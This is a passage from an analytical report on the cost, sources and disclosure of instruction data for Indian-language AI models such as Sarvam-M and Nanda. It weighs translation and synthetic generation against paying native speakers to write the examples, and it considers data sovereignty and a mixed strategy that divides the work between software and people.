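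Human work is harder to price. Chitale and colleagues paid native speakers $2 for each Updesh example they rated, which they describe as well above the usual rate. That works out at $12 an hour if a rating takes ten minutes. At the lower end, Karya, a Bengaluru nonprofit that recruits people in rural India to produce data for AI, has paid at least $5 an hour. The estimates for editing and writing below use these two hourly rates, because the $2 price covers only rating. The other assumptions are:

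- A dollar is worth ₹90.
- An Indian-language word takes two tokens. Singh, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Nanda Family*, measured 2.61 tokens per Hindi word for Llama 3 and 1.19 for their own Hindi models.
- To translate an example, the model reads 720 tokens, including its instructions, and writes 320.
- To generate an example from an Indian article, the model reads 4,000 tokens and writes 2,500, most of them reasoning that the developer discards.
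- Editing an example takes a person 10 minutes. Writing one takes 30 minutes, and a second person spends 10 minutes checking it.
- Prices and working times are the same in every language.

The cost of human work is then

cost = N × L × w × t / 60

N is the number of examples per language, L the number of languages, w the hourly pay in dollars and t the minutes spent on each example.

| Method | Per million words | 100,000 examples in Hindi | 100,000 in each of 22 languages |
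|---|---|---|---|
| Translation by Sarvam-105B | $1 | $17 | $370 |
| Generation by Sarvam-105B from Indian articles | $7 | $114 | $2,500 |
| Translation by Google | $120 | $1,900 | $42,000 |
| Rating by native speakers at $2 each | $12,500 | $200,000 | $4.4 million |
| Editing translated or generated text | $5,200–12,500 | $83,000–200,000 | $1.8–4.4 million |
| Writing from scratch, with a check | $20,800–50,000 | $333,000–800,000 | $7.3–17.6 million |

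Exact software prices hardly matter. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs more than five times as much as Sarvam's model (Kanchwala, *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*), but generating the Hindi set at that price would still cost only about $650. The estimates for human work depend much more on the assumptions. If a careful answer took an hour to write instead of half an hour, the figure in the last row would rise by three quarters. The table leaves out recruitment, management and taxes.

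Human checking is expensive even when a model writes the data. Microsoft's raters checked 2,000 Updesh examples in five languages for about $4,000. Rating all 9.5 million at the same price would have cost $19 million, which helps explain why the team relied on automatic filters for the rest.

A well-funded company could afford to commission native data. Sarvam AI has raised close to $349 million since 2023 (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*). The Hindi set would cost at most 0.2 percent of that, and all 22 languages would cost between 2 and 5 percent. But Sarvam's revenue in the last financial year was ₹45.1 crore, or about $5 million, and a university laboratory has far less money.

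Developers may also need fewer than 100,000 examples. OpenAI's contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 requests for InstructGPT, and writing the same number in Hindi would cost $43,000 to $104,000. Chitale and colleagues cite LIMA, an English project whose developers got good results from about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. LIMA's base model was already strong in English, though, so a model that is weak in Odia would probably need more than 1,000.

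### Writers, experts, licences and upkeep

Writing and checking the Hindi set would take about 67,000 hours, or 37 people working full time for a year. Employing several hundred people part time would make the data reflect more kinds of Indian life for the same total wages, but would cost more to organise. Finding enough people is much harder in some of the other languages, such as Sanskrit, which fewer than 25,000 Indians named as their mother tongue in the 2011 census.

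Software is also less reliable in small languages. When Microsoft's team used Qwen to translate into Assamese, the output was often in Bengali, which uses nearly the same script. Sarvam's documentation lists only ten Indian languages for its 105-billion-parameter model, so a developer would need another model for the other 12.

Data in larger languages may help models with smaller ones. Chitale and colleagues tested their models on translation in 16 languages missing from Updesh, among them Bodo, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri, Sanskrit and Santali. Models trained on Updesh did better than those trained on the other instruction sets, but their average scores were still only about 25 out of 100. A model could also translate well into Santali without knowing Santal customs, such as what people expect at a wedding.

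Some answers need an expert as well as a native speaker. If a tenth of the Hindi examples concerned medicine, law or tax, and a professional charging $30 an hour spent ten minutes on each, the review would add $50,000 to the cost. For national law, an expert could approve an answer once before translators put it into the other languages. But an answer that depends on state law may be wrong in another state. Gujarat and Bihar ban the sale of alcohol to most people, so an answer about buying wine for a party in Mumbai would be bad advice in Ahmedabad, Gujarat.

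Licences limit which models can supply examples. OpenAI's terms have forbidden customers from using its models' output to build competing models. Airavata's developers avoided GPT-4 data because of such restrictions. Developers can instead use models with permissive licences, such as DeepSeek R1 from China or Sarvam-105B. Vaidya and colleagues point out that a model built on Llama or Gemma inherits the licence of its base model.

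Indian facts go out of date too. India replaced its colonial-era penal code in 2024, so an example that cites the old section numbers now misleads users. If 5 percent of the Hindi examples needed replacing each year, the annual cost would be $17,000 to $40,000. But examples can outlast the models trained on them. Sarvam AI released Sarvam-M in May 2025 and has already withdrawn it from its online service. A developer could spread the cost of native data by using it to train several generations of models.

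### What developers disclose

In January 2025, Vaidya and colleagues reviewed 28 models that could be used in Indian languages and found information about training data for only 17. Developers of newer models often describe their methods in some detail without saying how much data came from each source.

The fullest account is Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M*. The company collected 11.5 million requests from datasets on Hugging Face, removed duplicates, kept the English ones and selected 3.7 million that were varied and fairly difficult. It then translated about a third of these into ten Indian languages, using small Llama models it had trained for this under the supervision of language experts. Hindi made up 28 percent of the translations and each of the other nine languages 8 percent. Half of the translated text was in the language's own script, a quarter mixed the language with English, and a quarter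 was in Latin letters.

Language models also wrote the answers. Sarvam AI found that DeepSeek R1 gave the best answers in formal Indian languages, but some had a political slant. One user asked what would have happened if the Democrats had won the 2010 midterm elections and redrawn American voting districts in their favour. The answer explained that China does not interfere in other countries' internal affairs. This is a clear case of a foreign norm, in this case the Chinese government's, entering an Indian company's training data. Sarvam AI flagged about 0.5 percent of its examples for various kinds of bias. To replace those answers, it used a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove Chinese censorship, and it adjusted some of the prompts.

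The company then used a Llama model to pick out answers that ought to reflect Indian life, about 5 percent of the examples, and prompted a model to rewrite them with an Indian slant. One of the requests was for a plan to help a character called Sarah move from hospitality into technology.

Sarvam AI rewrote only five percent of the answers, but most of the data had nothing to do with culture. The company translated 30 percent of its coding, mathematics and reasoning requests and 50 percent of the others. If the translated requests made up exactly a third of the total, coding, mathematics and reasoning must have accounted for about five sixths of all requests. If all the rewritten answers came from the remaining sixth, the company rewrote about 30 percent of the answers in that group. Even so, Sarvam-M later suggested pizza and Oprah Winfrey to Indian writers.

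The table below follows the developers' own accounts. "Undisclosed" means that the account gives no share or number.

| Model | Translated | Adapted by Indian editors | Synthetic | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | All 22,000 Hindi instructions in the published list | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Experts wrote starting prompts for the safety data; number undisclosed |
| Sarvam-M | About a third of the requests | None described; a model rewrote about 5% of the answers for India | Answers from language models | None described |
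| Sarvam 30B and 105B | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Some of the requests; share undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Sarvam-105B-1711 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Nanda is a pair of Hindi models from a university and two companies, mostly in the United Arab Emirates. Its developers checked the translated instructions by hand. Their published data list also includes 39,000 English instructions and 2.6 million exercises in converting Hindi between scripts. The translated instructions make up about a third of the ordinary requests but less than 1 percent of the whole list. The list leaves out proprietary data that the developers also used. The paper gives the size of the safety dataset as 200,000 examples in the text but 20,000 in a table.

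Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes taking requests from open datasets and filling the gaps with synthetic ones. The company produced all the answers itself and built a safety dataset that includes risks specific to India. Sarvam doesn't specify whether people or models wrote these examples.

In November 2026 the company updated the larger model, now called Sarvam-105B-1711. Its score on the company's Indian-language tests rose from 30.1 to 79.1, as 葉 (2026) reports in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*, a Taiwanese news article. The model's documentation mentions only that the weights changed, so it is unclear whether new Indian data produced the gain. Kanchwala reports that the company is also releasing its training recipes, which may show whether it did.

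The origin of Krutrim-2's instruction data is unclear. Rachamalla and colleagues published Pragyaan several months after Krutrim released the model and used Krutrim-2 to test the new data, so Pragyaan probably doesn't describe the model's original instruction data. Krutrim has called the fine-tuning of its first model "India-centric", which could refer to the data's subjects, its writers or both.

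BharatGen says that about a quarter of the pretraining text for Param-1's base model was in an Indian language, but that figure doesn't show who wrote the model's instruction data. Chariot Artificial Intelligence launched its Chariot-1 models on 26 November 2026. Free Press Journal's *India Unveils Home-Grown Chariot-1 AI Models* describes a common alphabet that represents 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts with 350 letters. Indian text written in this alphabet takes up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than in OpenAI's system. This makes a model cheaper to train and run, but it doesn't affect whether the model recommends an Indian breakfast such as poha or a Western one such as oatmeal.

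### Public data programmes

The government's language programme, Bhashini, began in 2022 and concentrates on translation and speech. Its Bhasha Daan ("language donation") website asks the public to record sentences, transcribe speech, translate text and check one another's work. These contributions help software understand and speak Indian languages, but they aren't instruction data, because contributors don't write requests and good answers to them.

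Developers do use public translation data. Sarvam-M's training included sentence pairs from a collection that AI4Bharat released with IndicTrans2. Such data improves a model's Hindi, but better sentence pairs also improve translation software, which can make it cheaper to translate English examples.

AIKosh, the government's data portal, distributes datasets and models made by others, including Updesh and Sarvam's models. It could also host native instruction data if someone paid to have it written. AIKosh's listing for Sarvam-M describes a character that "authentically reflects and emphasizes Indian cultural values". That description is generous, because Sarvam had another model rewrite about 5 percent of Sarvam-M's answers.

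The IndiaAI Mission provides both AIKosh and much of the subsidised computing. The cabinet approved ₹10,372 crore for the mission in 2024, with about ₹4,560 crore set aside for computing and about ₹200 crore for a datasets platform. According to Kanchwala, about 20 startups received a 40 percent discount on renting graphics chips, and the subsidy went to the companies that rent them out. Sarvam AI trained its 105-billion-parameter model on chips rented this way.

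At ₹90 to the dollar, the high estimate for native data in all 22 languages is ₹158 crore. That would use up most of the money for the datasets platform but equals only about 3.5 percent of the computing budget. The government could require each startup that receives the computing subsidy to publish a few thousand examples by Indian writers. Competing companies have little reason to publish such data voluntarily, because each would prefer to use data that a rival had paid for.

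### Sovereignty and imported examples

Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, warned at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026 that India could become a "digital colony". He said Indians send their questions abroad, foreign companies use them to improve their models, and India rents the results. He compared this to colonial trade, when India exported cotton and imported cloth.

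The government's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (Press Information Bureau, 2026) makes the related argument that home-grown models must learn from "Indian languages, local data, and real-world contexts".

Sarvam-M is an Indian product, but it is far from that aim. Its base model was French, its requests came from English datasets, and an American model translated them. A Chinese model supplied answers, and Google's Gemini graded 120,000 sample answers to train the software that scored the rest. The cotton comparison applies here too, because Sarvam AI was importing finished examples from abroad.

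The later models rely much less on foreign companies. Sarvam AI trained the 30- and 105-billion-parameter models from scratch in India, and anyone can download and run them, so no foreign supplier can withdraw them. But NVIDIA says its engineers helped build them, and Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* explains that Sarvam's translator for all 22 languages is built on a Google model.

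Sarvam AI's test of Indian-language ability also starts in English. The company wrote or collected 110 English requests, translated them into 22 languages, had Claude Opus 4 produce reference answers and used Gemini 3 as the judge. A model could score well by giving fluent Indian-language versions of answers an American model would approve.

Raghavan's warning is consistent with these practices, because the speech was mainly about who owns the models and where users' data goes. India can gain control over both while its developers still train on imported examples. A bank that wants to keep customers' records in the country has good reason to run a model on Indian computers, even if the model's training data came from a Chinese model. But Indian ownership is no evidence that a model has Indian manners or values, so buyers who care about those need to ask about its training data.

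If Indian companies trained on native data, that would also affect only some Indian users. ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May 2026, Gemini 229 million and Claude 72 million, according to Dhruvaraj. The choices of the three American companies that make these assistants matter more to most assistant users in India than Sarvam AI's choices do.

### Dividing the work between software and people

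Developers could translate mathematics and code, where the content is nearly the same everywhere, and pay people to write examples about culture, everyday advice and safety. For example, a Hindi set could have 80,000 examples translated by Google, 10,000 adapted by Indian editors, and 10,000 written and checked by Indians. At the prices above, it would cost $43,000 to $102,000, about an eighth of the price of having people write all 100,000. The same mixture in all 22 languages would cost $1 million to $2.2 million.

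Sarvam-M's results support the part about mathematics. It scored 82 percent on school arithmetic in romanised Indian languages, compared with 44 percent for the Mistral model it came from. On MILU's Indian-language exam questions, the scores were 75 and 59 percent. Sarvam-M reasoned step by step before answering, which may account for much of both gains. Still, its developers don't describe using any native instructions, so translation seems to be enough for mathematics.

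Some evidence also supports spending on safety. Nanda's developers tested their smaller model and Llama 3's chat model on two sets of risky Hindi prompts. On the automatically generated set, Nanda gave harmless answers 88.0 percent of the time and Llama 88.2 percent. On culturally sensitive prompts that native Hindi speakers wrote by hand, Nanda scored 89.3 percent and Llama 77.0 percent. The paper reports 212 handwritten prompts, but these percentages fit a test of 122. With 122 prompts, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about once in 100 tests.

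Hindi-focused safety data could plausibly explain the gain, but Nanda also had extra Hindi pretraining. NVIDIA's small Hindi model scored 91.8 percent on the same prompts without Nanda's dataset, so other methods can also reach that level.

Sarvam AI did almost the opposite. It translated a larger share of the general requests than of the mathematics and code, although general requests are the most likely to contain foreign assumptions. This makes sense if the aim is to teach a model to chat in Hindi, but it would be better to translate requests for neutral tasks such as summarising, and commission new requests about food, family and work.

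Deciding which examples are culturally neutral is the hardest part of a mixed strategy. Software can easily spot a question about Diwali, but a request for breakfast ideas or help with a difficult boss looks universal even though the answer depends on culture. Editors should therefore also read a sample of the examples classed as neutral and remove answers that conflict with the native ones, such as pancakes where the native answer is idli, an example from Pragyaan.

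The proportions also affect a model's skills. Nanda's developers left translation, cross-language summarising and script conversion out of the smaller model's training because those examples made the model worse. A lot of translated mathematics could likewise weaken what a model learns from a small amount of advice. Developers can give the native examples more weight by repeating them during training, though too many repetitions would teach the model to copy a few writers' phrases.

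If the budget is limited, the first native examples should be ordinary requests that don't mention India, with answers from people in different states and circumstances. Safety examples about caste, religion, family pressure and Indian law should come next. Examples about festivals and monuments can come later, because models can generate them cheaply from published sources, and paying people to check them costs less than paying people to write them.
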